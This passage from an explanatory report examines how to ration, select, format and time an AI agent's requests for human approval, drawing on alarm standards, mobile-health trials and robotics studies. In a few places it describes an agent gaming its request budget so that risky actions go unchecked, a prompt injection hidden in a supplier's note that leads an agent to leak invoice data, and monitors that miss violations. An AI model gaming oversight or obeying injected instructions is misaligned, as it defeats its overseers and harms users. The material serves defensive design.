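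Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. Removing information about the person's recent correctness lowered accuracy in the simulated tests by at most 0.36 points. This information helped more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, raising accuracy in the tests by as much as 0.58 points when the drop was 15 percentage points. An operator whose overseers follow a predictable pattern might therefore gain much of the benefit from a simple schedule that sends fewer requests late in a session.

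Another weakness of information about correctness is that the system gets it only for cases the person handles. Mou and colleagues warn that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the person has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to find out. An agent's operator would also need a way to establish the right answer, which ordinary approvals do not provide.

### Alarm limits in process plants

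Control rooms in refineries and chemical plants have had numerical limits on interruptions for decades. According to a report published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, engineers came to accept in the late 1990s that alarm systems had to suit human limits. This led the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association to publish a guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). An American standard, ISA-18.2, and an international one, IEC 62682, cover the same subject. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as good practice.

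According to an article from Emerson, which sells control systems, all three documents give an average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term. An agent that made a request for each of 400 actions in an eight-hour day would average 50 requests an hour, more than four times that limit. A budget of 20 requests a day would average 2.5 an hour.

Even so, 12 requests an hour may not be a safe target for overseers. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act, whereas most of an agent's requests concern harmless actions. Watching the plant is also the control-room operator's main job, while the employee in the file-tidying example has other work. The limit itself rests largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents, and Emerson's article recommends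 it only as a starting point.

The standards are more useful for how they define a limit. An average can hide a dangerous burst. An operator who received 60 alarms in ten minutes and 36 over the rest of an eight-hour shift would still average 12 an hour. IChemE therefore defines an alarm flood separately, as starting at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The lower second threshold keeps a system from switching in and out of flood conditions when the rate hovers around ten. An agent could use the same pair of thresholds to stop work on risky tasks during a burst of requests and resume when the overseer has caught up.

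A plant that exceeds its alarm limit can often fix the causes of its alarms instead of hiding some of them. Snelgar's university thesis examined a site that had never managed its alarms and found that improving the worst ones could cut the alarm rate by 40%. An operator whose agent keeps exceeding its budget should likewise look for the few kinds of action that cause most of the requests. The usefulness of alarms matters as well as their number. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* asks companies to check whether their most important alarms help plant operators understand what is happening.

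### Health prompts rationed by algorithm

Phone apps that encourage healthy habits face a problem closer to an agent's, because each prompt may help now but make people ignore later ones. Researchers have tested one such app, HeartSteps, which suggests short walks, in four trials since 2015, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). At each possible moment in these trials, the app decides partly at random whether to send a prompt, so researchers can compare what people do with and without one.

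The first trial lasted six weeks and involved 37 inactive adults. Five times a day, the app had a 30% chance of sending a walking suggestion, for an average of 1.5 a day. The suggestions had less effect the longer people stayed in the study. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) used these results in *Personalized HeartSteps* to design an algorithm that limits prompts according to how many a person has recently received.

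The algorithm keeps a score called the dosage. At each of the five daily moments, it multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds one if the app has sent any suggestion since the previous moment. Someone who receives one suggestion after a long gap has a dosage of about 1, which halves in just under three days if no more arrive. Someone who receives one a day settles at an average of about 4. Unlike FALCON's counter, the dosage falls when the person receives no suggestions.

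The algorithm then estimates how much a suggestion would increase walking over the next half-hour and how much it would reduce later activity by adding to the dosage. The second quantity, which Liao and colleagues call η, is a working version of λ. The more likely it is that the immediate benefit exceeds η, the more likely the app is to send the suggestion. Each night, the algorithm updates both estimates from the person's own data.

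Even here, η was difficult to set. The team had to choose how far ahead to count lost activity and how much weight to give new data over the first trial's results. It used simulations to make these choices because the best ones depend on how noisy the data are, how much people's circumstances change and how long the study lasts. A later trial with 91 users still multiplied the dosage by 0.95 each time, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023). But *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that the users, the technology and the content of the prompts have all changed between HeartSteps trials. An estimate of η from one trial may not suit the next, and an agent that changes every few weeks would have the same problem.

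HeartSteps also has much better data than most overseers could provide. It records how many steps people take after every decision, whether or not it sent a prompt, and more steps are nearly always better. But an agent's operator seldom learns whether an approval was right. To estimate λ in the same way, the operator would have to vary the number of requests at random and measure the catch rate with seeded tests.

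*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes a year-long study of HeartSteps, in which the app sends fewer walking suggestions to people who stop responding, to give them a break. Reducing an agent's requests in the same way would be risky, because the result may be an unchecked action rather than a missed walk. An agent that gave a careless overseer fewer requests would also need to take fewer risky actions or pass them to someone else.

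### Making the budget last all day

An agent that sends a request whenever an action passes the 1% threshold could use up its 20 requests by noon. If harmful actions were spread evenly over the day, the employee would then stop about 0.4 harmful actions a day instead of 0.8. The HeartSteps app had this problem with its reminders to stand up, which were limited to an average of 2.5 a day. An office worker might sit still all morning, and on an inactive day the app could have over a hundred chances to send a reminder. The app therefore predicts how much more sitting the person will do and spreads the reminders accordingly. It also waits at least an hour after any other suggestion before sending a reminder.

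*Online Uniform Sampling* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2024) studies how to spread a budget over a day when the number of risky moments isn't known in advance. If the file-tidying agent knew it would face 50 risky actions, it could spread its 20 requests by asking about each action with a probability of 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If it planned for 50 and faced 100, it would run out of requests about halfway through. If it planned for the maximum of 400 and faced 50, it would ask about each with a probability of 5% and send only two or three requests.

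The algorithm by Liu and colleagues starts with a low, partly random guess at the number of risky actions. Whenever the actual count passes the guess, the algorithm multiplies the guess by about 2.7 and the agent asks less often. With a budget of 20 requests and a first guess of 30, the agent would ask about 25% of the time for the first 30 risky actions, 9% for the next 51 and 2% for the 140 after that. The chance of asking would never fall to zero, however long the day lasted.

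Because of this caution, the agent would send only about nine of its 20 requests on an ordinary day with 50 risky actions. Liu's team use a score that combines how much of the budget the algorithm uses with how evenly it spreads the requests. For budgets this small compared with the length of the day, they prove only that the algorithm achieves at least 23% of the score possible with perfect foresight.

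A second version starts from a predicted range for the number of risky moments. On recorded days from the first HeartSteps trial, it did better than the version without a prediction. It also did better than the method from *Just-in-Time but Not Too Much*, which relied on a single forecast and could use up its budget early even when the forecast was fairly accurate. A file-tidying agent may be able to predict this number well, since it can count the folders it has left.

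These methods keep to the budget only on average, so some days will exceed it. An operator who wants a firm limit has to add one. The methods also treat all risky moments as equally important, which is more appropriate for reminders to stand up than for file deletions.

### Reserves for urgent cases and minimums for skill

Liu and colleagues give each level of risk its own budget. An operator can similarly reserve some requests for urgent questions. Suppose the file-tidying agent has two urgent questions a day on average, and they arise independently. A reserve of five requests would leave 15 for ordinary questions and be too small on about one day in 60. But urgent questions often arise together, for example when one faulty rule affects many folders, so the reserve would be too small more often than that.

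The operator has to decide what happens to an action when no requests are left. The agent could hold the action until the next day, send it to an automated reviewer, or take it and log it. Holding is the safest choice for anything hard to undo, and it also avoids a bad incentive. If actions went ahead freely once the budget ran out, an agent rewarded for finishing its work could learn to use up its requests on trivial questions and leave risky actions until later. Urgent cases should still reach a person even when no requests are left, because the limit is meant to keep the overseer attentive enough to deal with them.

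The budget should also limit the total requests each person receives from all agents, because three agents that each stay within a limit of 20 requests a day could still send the same employee 60.

A budget can be too small as well as too large. An overseer who sees one request a week gets little practice, may come to expect that nothing is ever wrong, and gives the operator almost no information about the catch rate. FALCON sets a lower limit on the share of cases the person handles. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this preserves skill, because their simulated people could not lose any. HeartSteps keeps the chance of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80% whenever the person is available, partly so that it can continue learning. With five opportunities a day, a person who is always available gets at least one suggestion every two days on average.

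No study has established the minimum practice that an agent's overseer needs. If the file-tidying agent became so reliable that only two actions a day passed the 1% threshold, the operator could send the employee a few more, chosen from kinds of action the employee had not judged recently. If even those would waste the employee's time, the weekly hand-tidying suggested earlier could provide the practice instead.

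## Choosing what to ask and in what form

A budget of 20 requests a day lets the file-tidying agent ask about only one action in twenty, so it matters which actions it chooses. The budget example assumed that the agent could already rank its actions by risk. In practice, it has to learn the ranking from the employee's answers, and it gets answers only about the actions it asks about.

### Adaptive feedback selection

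Anand and Saisubramanian designed a method called adaptive feedback selection, which chooses both the situations to ask about and the form of answer to request. It works in rounds:

1. Group similar situations into clusters, because side effects tend to go with particular features, such as a carpet or a type of file.
2. Give each cluster a weight based on how much the latest answers about it contradicted the agent's predictions.
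3. Divide the round's requests among the clusters by weight, with at least one for each, and pick situations at random within each cluster.
4. Choose one format, such as approvals or corrections, for the whole round.

The method measures contradiction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. A cluster's weight is its average divergence divided by the total for all clusters. Suppose the file-tidying agent has clusters for archiving, merging, moving and renaming. In the first round, each gets five of the 20 requests. If archiving then accounts for 50% of the divergence, merging for 30%, moving for 15% and renaming for 5%, they get 10, 6, 3 and 1 requests in the next round.

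To choose a format, the method gives each one a score and picks the highest:

score = ψ ÷ (V × C) + √(ln t ÷ n)

ψ is the chance that the person will answer in that format, and C is the time or effort that answering takes. V is the average divergence that remained between the answers and the agent's predictions after the agent last learned from that format. The paper calls V "information gain", but the formula divides by V because a small V means that the agent's predictions fit the answers well. The second term makes the agent more likely to try formats it has rarely used. In it, t is the round number and n is the number of times the person has answered in that format, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

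Suppose that by the tenth round the employee has answered seven rounds of approvals and two of corrections. Approvals have ψ = 0.9, V = 0.5 and C = 1, so they score 1.8 + 0.57 = 2.37. Corrections have ψ = 0.5, V = 0.1 and C = 3, so they score 1.67 + 1.07 = 2.74. The agent asks for corrections because they score higher, even though they take three times the effort and the employee is less likely to provide them.

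Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated worlds. In the first, a city robot damaged grass, more severely where there were puddles. In the second, a robot could break vases. In the third, a robot pushed a box across hazard zones but could avoid harm by wrapping the box first. The fourth was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars. In every world, the method caused less harm than the best alternative or about as much. The alternatives included always using the format that took the least effort, always using the one most likely to get an answer, and asking about random situations.

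Avoiding harm usually made the task itself more costly:

| World | Task cost with no feedback | With adaptive selection | With the true penalties known |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box pushing | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 1,726.5 | 3,759.8 |

In the vase world, the task cost was 75% higher than with no feedback and 16% higher than with perfect knowledge of the penalties, so the paper is generous in concluding that the method does not substantially affect task performance. In Freeway, by contrast, avoiding harm also gets the chicken across sooner, because a car that hits it knocks it back.

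The best order of formats varied too. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box-pushing world and after them in the vase world. This supports choosing the format as learning proceeds instead of fixing the order beforehand.

### What long use does to the method

The method assumes that every answer is accurate and that ψ never changes, but ψ can fall if an employee tires of supplying corrections. If the true chance of a correction dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, corrections would score only 1.74 and the agent should switch to approvals. With ψ fixed at 0.5, it would keep asking for corrections and usually not get them.

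Inaccurate answers do more damage. The agent starts by predicting that every action is harmless, so an employee who approves archiving requests without reading them never contradicts it. The divergence for archiving falls towards zero, and the agent asks mostly about other actions. If the employee approves everything, V for approvals also falls towards zero, which makes the score for approvals very large. Because careless approval looks like successful learning, the agent asks fewer questions about the actions that the employee isn't checking and prefers the format that the employee answers carelessly.

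An operator could re-estimate ψ and C from the last few weeks of requests and multiply ψ by the measured catch rate for each format. A format that people answered without reading would then lose its advantage. Nobody has tested this change, and Anand and Saisubramanian leave studies with real users to future work.

### Asking which side effects matter

An agent can instead ask permission before making a given kind of change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the agent's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the user permits the change, so an unanswered request delays the agent instead of causing harm. Adaptive feedback selection, by contrast, initially marks unjudged actions as harmless.

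The agent first discards questions whose answers could not affect its plans. In one example, a robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch. Depending on what the user permits, it might dirty a carpet, move one of two boxes or open a door. A third box and another door are never on its best route, so it doesn't ask about them.

It then chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's regret is how much better the agent could have done by asking a different one, and its maximum regret is the largest value across everything the user might want. Suppose the file-tidying agent can finish a job in 20 minutes using only permitted changes, in 12 if it may merge duplicate reports, and in 8 if it may archive old price lists, but it can ask only one question. If it asks about merging, the worst outcome is that merging is forbidden but archiving would have been allowed, which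 wastes 12 minutes. If it asks about archiving, the worst outcome wastes only 8 minutes, so it should ask about archiving.

The team ran 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their method found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret. A simpler method built its question in steps, each time adding all the carpets that one promising route would dirty. The simpler method did nearly as well when the agent could ask about very few carpets or almost all of them. The team's method had its largest advantage when all ten carpets affected the route and the agent could ask about four.

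This method improves on a plan that is already safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same team, considers an agent that has no safe plan and wants to find one, or show that none exists, with as few questions as possible. The agent should often start with a permission that every plan needs. Suppose each plan requires changing the sales folder, which the employee would allow with a probability of 50%, and also either archiving or merging, each with a probability of 60%. Asking first about archiving, because a "yes" is more likely, takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about the sales folder takes 1.7, because a "no" immediately shows that no safe plan exists. In simulations, two quick rules based on this idea needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which required about 41 seconds of computation per question when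 there were 14 carpets.

Both methods need a list of features that the user understands and an agent that can predict which features each plan would change. They also assume that the agent can't infer from permission to change one feature whether it may change another. An office has too many files for the agent to ask about each one, so the operator would have to define broader permissions, such as archiving anything that nobody has opened for a year. One answer could then replace hundreds of requests, but a careless "yes" would be as risky as a broad "always allow" rule.

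### Asking only in new or risky situations

Robotics researchers have most directly studied how to request help under a budget. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that learns by imitating a person and hands over control when a situation is new or risky. They measure novelty by training several copies of the robot's controller on different samples of the person's demonstrations and checking how much the copies disagree about what to do. They define risk as one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish its task, with later success counting for less.

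The operator chooses how often the system should ask, such as at 1% of moments, and the system sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that only 1% of past situations scored above each one. Because either score can trigger a request, the total can approach twice the chosen rate. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of moments and risk at 0.79%. An operator who wants 20 requests from 400 actions, or 5%, should therefore start with about 2.5% for each score.

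In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 49 without either the novelty score or the risk score, and in 57 when the person watched continuously during training and decided when to step in. But the person performed about 44 actions in each successful training attempt when the robot decided when to interrupt, compared with about 20 when the person decided. The budget limits how often the robot interrupts but not how long each interruption lasts.

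Hoque's team also had ten people play a card-matching game while supervising three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and people found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs under the next best method. People also stepped in less often, 7.9 times instead of 10. The sessions show that well-chosen requests reduce disruption, but they were too short to show whether people stay attentive for months.

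Later work has mostly tried to replace the two scores. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train the agent to predict when a person would step in, using the moments when its choice differed from the person's. The agent asks for help less often as its choices come to match the person's. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency.

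*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate vision model to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot asks for help if progress suddenly drops or stalls. This rule does not need recalibrating each time the robot learns. On each of four simulated tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 at its best setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts that trigger a request and the share of successful attempts that do not.

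A score that correctly classified 96% of both harmful and harmless file actions would use the budget very well, sending about 18 requests a day that included, on average, 1.9 of the two harmful actions. But these scores detect a robot that is failing at its task, and an agent can cause a side effect while its task is going well. When the agent archives the price list, for example, the folder looks tidier and progress goes up. To detect this kind of harm, the agent would need a risk score based on people's judgements, and the judgements it has depend on which actions it has asked about.

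### How selection creates blind spots

If the agent asks only about actions with high risk scores, it never learns about harms that the score misses, because it gets no answers that could raise a low score. Cai and colleagues show a driving simulation in which a score based on disagreement gave no warning when the car ahead turned suddenly, but triggered a request for help on a bend that the agent could already handle. Their own method learns from what a person would have done, so it could share that person's blind spots.

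Random requests can break this cycle, but only if they target the right actions. In the budget example, the 20 highest-scored actions include an average of 1.6 of the day's two harmful ones. Suppose the other 0.4 all come from archiving files that colleagues still use, which the agent does because it scores archiving as safe. Suppose also that each day the agent archives 16 low-scored files, that the 16 highest-scored actions include an average of 1.45 harmful ones, and that the employee catches half of the harmful actions they are asked about.

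| How the agent chooses 20 requests | Harms stopped a day | Average wait before the employee catches a wrongly archived file |
|---|---|---|
| 20 highest scores | 0.80 | Never |
| 16 highest scores, 4 at random from all other actions | 0.73 | 480 working days |
| 16 highest scores, 1 at random from the rest of each of four kinds of action | 0.74 | 80 working days |

Four purely random requests a day would let through about 35 extra harms before the employee first caught the problem, nearly two years later. Choosing one at random from each kind of action works much better because archiving is a small category, so a random request there is more likely to hit a harmful case. Adaptive feedback selection similarly reserves at least one request for every cluster.

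With one request per kind, the agent would let through about five extra harms during the 80-day wait. If the agent learned from the first catch to stop archiving files in use, it would prevent 0.4 harms a day and make up for the extra harms in about three weeks. But one catch may not be enough, and the employee may catch fewer than half of these cases because the price list looks out of date. Once a random request reveals a problem, the operator should temporarily send more requests about that kind of action.

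Clusters and novelty scores help only if the agent records the facts that make an action harmful. For example, without a log of who opens each file, a price list still in use falls into the same cluster as a hundred obsolete ones.

The random requests should look the same as the others so the employee does not learn to skip them. If the system records the probability of choosing each request, the answers can also help estimate missed harm.

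### Questions that people can answer

The questions that would teach an agent the most can be nearly impossible for a person to answer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour. Their system chose pairs for which several models of the person's preferences predicted different answers, but the two clips often looked identical to people. Hejna and Sadigh therefore added a button to skip a question and included more pairs chosen at random.

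A better selection rule can avoid many questions that are too close to call. It calculates

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's preferences

If the agent asks which of two nearly identical folder names is better and cannot predict the answer, its uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. But the employee doesn't care and would answer at random, so the randomness in the answer is also one bit, and subtracting it leaves a gain of zero. If the agent is equally unsure whether the sales team still uses a price list, but the employee knows, the gain is a full bit. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) cites earlier research in which choosing questions by this gain led to faster learning and easier questions than a common alternative, choosing questions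 that rule out as many possible preferences as they can.

Selecting queries cleverly does not always work better than selecting them at random. Hejna and Sadigh cite evidence that it often needs about as much data in practice, and in their own tests it helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. An overseer's task is different because harm is so rare that even a mediocre risk score should find more of it than random selection would.

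Some questions are clear, but the person asked does not know the answer. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes an agent for web tasks that asks for a demonstration only if past results suggest that its teacher can solve the problem. The file-tidying system could similarly track which kinds of question the employee usually answers with "not sure" and send those to the sales team.

Every request should offer "not sure" as an answer, and the agent should treat it as neither approval nor rejection. Without that option, an employee who is unsure has to guess, and the agent generalises from the guess. If the action could do harm, the agent should wait until someone can answer before taking it.

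The format of feedback also affects how accurate people are. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had 20 students help a simulated car climb out of a valley. Ten judged whether its last move was right, and ten told it which way to go next. Suggestions were almost twice as accurate as judgements, and people who made suggestions helped on more than twice as many steps. The judgements were positive 66% of the time.

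Much of this difference may come from the test itself. People had about half a second to respond. A late suggestion was usually still correct because the best direction rarely changed from one moment to the next, but a late judgement could apply to a different move. An employee with half a minute to read a request would not have this problem. The experiment is still a reason to sometimes ask "Where should this file go?" instead of always asking whether the agent's choice is acceptable.

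Explaining an answer takes more effort than giving it. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that explaining why a chatbot's response is wrong "is hard", and others had the same difficulty. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), most people liked having a few common reasons to choose from, while forms with several open questions looked long and could discourage them. After a rejection, the file-tidying system could offer "still in use", "wrong folder" and "other", with an optional text box, since the agent would learn much more from "still in use" than from a plain "no".

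The system should also merge duplicate questions before sending them. If one rule would rename 30 files, the employee should see one question that states the rule, gives the number of files and shows a few examples, including the least typical one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh likewise suggest that if the user's answer would be the same for every box, the robot should ask about only one. Merging works only if the cases are alike. A single question about archiving 30 price lists would hide the one that the sales team uses.

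### Showing what the action will do

A request that describes only the next step may leave out what makes that step harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the request doesn't show where the data came from.

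The team tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The second and third screens each added information to the one before. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them into a statement of what the action would do.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
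|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth screen than with the third, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The fourth screen did not help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

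At 20 requests a day, the file-tidying employee would spend about six minutes more a day on the fourth screen than on the first. If each missed harm is as bad as losing 600 minutes, the extra time is worthwhile even if the catch rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. An increase in wrong rejections could be a bigger drawback than the extra time. If the rate rose as much as it did in the study, the employee would wrongly reject about one more harmless action a day, and the agent would learn from that mistake. The real effects could be quite different, because half of the study's requests were harmful and each session lasted only about 20 minutes. The screen might also lose some of its benefit once people had seen it hundreds of times.

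Hossain and colleagues recommend that a request quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect and link each claim to evidence. A separate monitor should supply these facts so that the request doesn't rely on the agent's own account. If the monitor cannot establish something, the screen should mark it as unknown rather than imply that the action is safe.

A request should also state whether anyone can undo the action, how, and for how long, since this affects how much harm a mistaken approval could do. For the price list, the system could write: "Move 'Sales prices' to the archive? Four people opened it last Monday. You can restore it for 30 days." The employee could then choose "archive", "leave it" or "not sure". A request that said only "Archive 1 old file?" would be quicker to read but wouldn't show that people had used the file on Monday.

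A clear summary can also mislead if the monitor is wrong. In a separate test, the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations, and a screen built on its findings might have made some of those look safe. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study of whether reviewers notice when summaries are deliberately made wrong or incomplete.

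## Grouping and timing requests

A clear request can still arrive at a bad time. If the file-tidying agent spread its 20 daily requests evenly, it would interrupt the employee every 24 minutes. If it saved them all for the evening, a mistake at 9 a.m. could affect the rest of the day's work. The operator has to decide how much the agent may do between checks and when the employee should receive them.

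### Before, during or after the work

An agent can ask for human feedback before each risky action, at checkpoints during a job, once for a whole plan, or in a daily review of finished work.

| When the agent asks | What the overseer can prevent | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The action itself | Frequent interruptions, with little view of the whole job | Irreversible actions |
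| At checkpoints | Further damage from a recent error | Too late for immediate harm | Reversible actions that later work builds on |
| Once for a whole plan | A wrong goal or rule | The agent may depart from the plan or find something unexpected | Long jobs, combined with later checks |
| In a daily review | The same mistake tomorrow | An error can spread for a whole day | Reversible actions whose damage grows slowly |

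An agent needs a person's answer before it takes an irreversible action. A checkpoint can provide that answer only if the agent waits for it before acting. The size of a step is a poor guide to whether the agent should wait. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click is risky if it confirms a destructive operation.

Reviewing several actions together can also reveal harm that no single action shows, as with the auditor's report in Hossain and colleagues' example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to approving every action, including reviewing plans before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions.

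Most jobs need a combination. The file-tidying agent might show its plan in the morning, ask before merging documents if it cannot keep the originals, stop for a check after each group of folders, and leave renamed files for a daily review.

### A model for placing checkpoints

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, including booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. They usually checked whether the result matched what they wanted and, if it didn't, read through the steps from the beginning to find the error, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from the faulty step onwards.

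The model places checkpoints to minimise the expected time a user needs to get the whole task done correctly. Its inputs are the chance that the agent gets each step right and the times needed to confirm a result, inspect one step during diagnosis, and redo one step. The time spent explaining a correction does not affect the schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

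For one stretch of work between two checks,

expected time = confirmation time + sum over possible first errors of [chance of that error × (diagnosis + correction + redo time)]

The model adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It starts from the last step, which always ends with a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every earlier position.

In the shopping task that Zhou's team later tested, the agent took eight steps and had an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so it would complete all eight correctly about 34% of the time. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If step 2 went wrong and the user checked only at the end, the agent would have to redo seven steps, which would take 140 seconds. A check after step 4 would reduce that to three steps and 60 seconds.

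The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, the model checked after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and only at the end when it was right 99% of the time. If the agent was unreliable in one part of the task, the checks clustered there.

Two of the model's assumptions fit side effects poorly. The first is that every earlier step is correct once the user confirms a later one. That works for a shopping cart whose contents are all on the screen, but a tidy folder at step 20 does not show that the agent was right to archive the price list at step 3. The second is that users always find the error, although people in the team's first study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 attempts.

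### What the 48-person study found

Zhou's team then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person completed seven short tasks in a session of about 15 minutes, and the agent made an error in six of them.

Average completion time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check only at the end. People spent more time on confirmation in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

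Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The average saving therefore partly depends on where the researchers placed the errors.

People spent 78% of their time on these tasks waiting for the agent. An employee who does something else while the agent runs would benefit less from a shorter wait and lose more from each interruption. The study measured time and preference over a few minutes, so it cannot show whether people would still read the checks carefully after several weeks. Participants also had far more reason to look for errors, which occurred in six out of seven tasks, than an overseer who sees harm in 0.5% of actions.

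People wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as adding groceries to a cart, but the agents often failed at shopping. The model schedules checks by error rate and time. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work, so an operator would have to add those separately.

### A simple rule for the interval

A rougher calculation is enough for an agent that works continuously. Suppose each check costs c minutes, the agent makes an error at a rate of p per action, and every further action after an error adds d minutes to the repair. If the overseer checks after every n actions, the checks cost c/n per action. An error occurs, on average, halfway between two checks, so about n/2 actions follow it before the overseer catches it. This gives

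cost per action = c/n + pdn/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

n = √(2c ÷ pd)

For the file-tidying agent, p is 0.005. If c is 2 minutes and d is 1 minute, the best interval is about 28 actions, or 14 checks a day. Checks and repairs would together take about 57 minutes a day. That total would rise to more than 13 hours with a check after every action, and to nearly seven hours with one check a day.

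The inputs can be rough, because an interval half or twice the best length raises the cost by only 25%. An operator would have to misjudge the error rate by a factor of four to choose an interval that far off.

In this rule, c should include only the time a check takes regardless of how many actions it covers, including the time needed to recover from the interruption. Reading time adds the same amount per action at any interval, so it does not change the best interval. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. Adding ten minutes of recovery to c would lengthen the best interval from 28 actions to about 69.

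The rule also shows which work can wait for a daily review. The best interval reaches 400 actions, a full day's work, when each further action adds only 0.005 minutes (0.3 seconds) to the repair. A badly named file that nobody else uses might meet that condition, but a misplaced folder would not if the agent keeps moving documents into it. The rule does not apply to irreversible harm, which a reviewer cannot repair later.

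Checkpoints can also depend on time or events. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that reviews its own results after 10 uses of outside tools or 5 minutes of work, excluding idle time. Before starting a plan, it looks for ambiguities and asks the user about any unresolved choice that matters. These reviews could run between human checks, so a person sees mainly the questions the agent cannot resolve.

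### When the checks work badly

The simple rule assumes that each check finds every error. If a check catches only a share q, and the overseer can catch a missed error at a later check, it takes 1/q checks on average to find one. The first check comes after about n/2 further actions and each additional check after another n, so

cost per action = c/n + pdn(1/q − 1/2)

If q is 50%, an error lasts three times as long as it would with perfect checks. The best interval falls from 28 actions to about 16, and checks rise from 14 a day to about 25.

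The rule therefore leads to more frequent checks when the catch rate is low, which can lower the catch rate further. At a catch rate of 50%, shortening the interval from 28 actions to 16 would reduce the time lost each day from about 113 minutes to 98. But if the extra interruptions pushed the catch rate below about 41%, the change would lose more time than it saved. At 35%, the formula would give an interval of 13 actions, and an operator who kept following it could wear the overseer down further.

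Improving each check may save more time than checking more often. If better information raised the catch rate from 50% to 70% at the original interval of 28, the daily total would fall to about 81 minutes, a reduction about twice as large as the one from more frequent checks.

Repeating a check also helps only if the overseer has a new chance to notice the error. An employee who approved archiving the price list because it looked old will probably make the same mistake at the next checkpoint, while someone from the sales team might notice the error at the first one.

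Careless checks can also make the system check too rarely. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the agent's estimated accuracy as it succeeds or fails. Suppose the system starts with 18 successes and 2 failures, an estimate of 90%. If it counts 20 approvals given without reading the work as successes, the estimate rises to 38 out of 40, or 95%, and the model spaces its checks further apart. Only results that someone has checked should raise the estimate.

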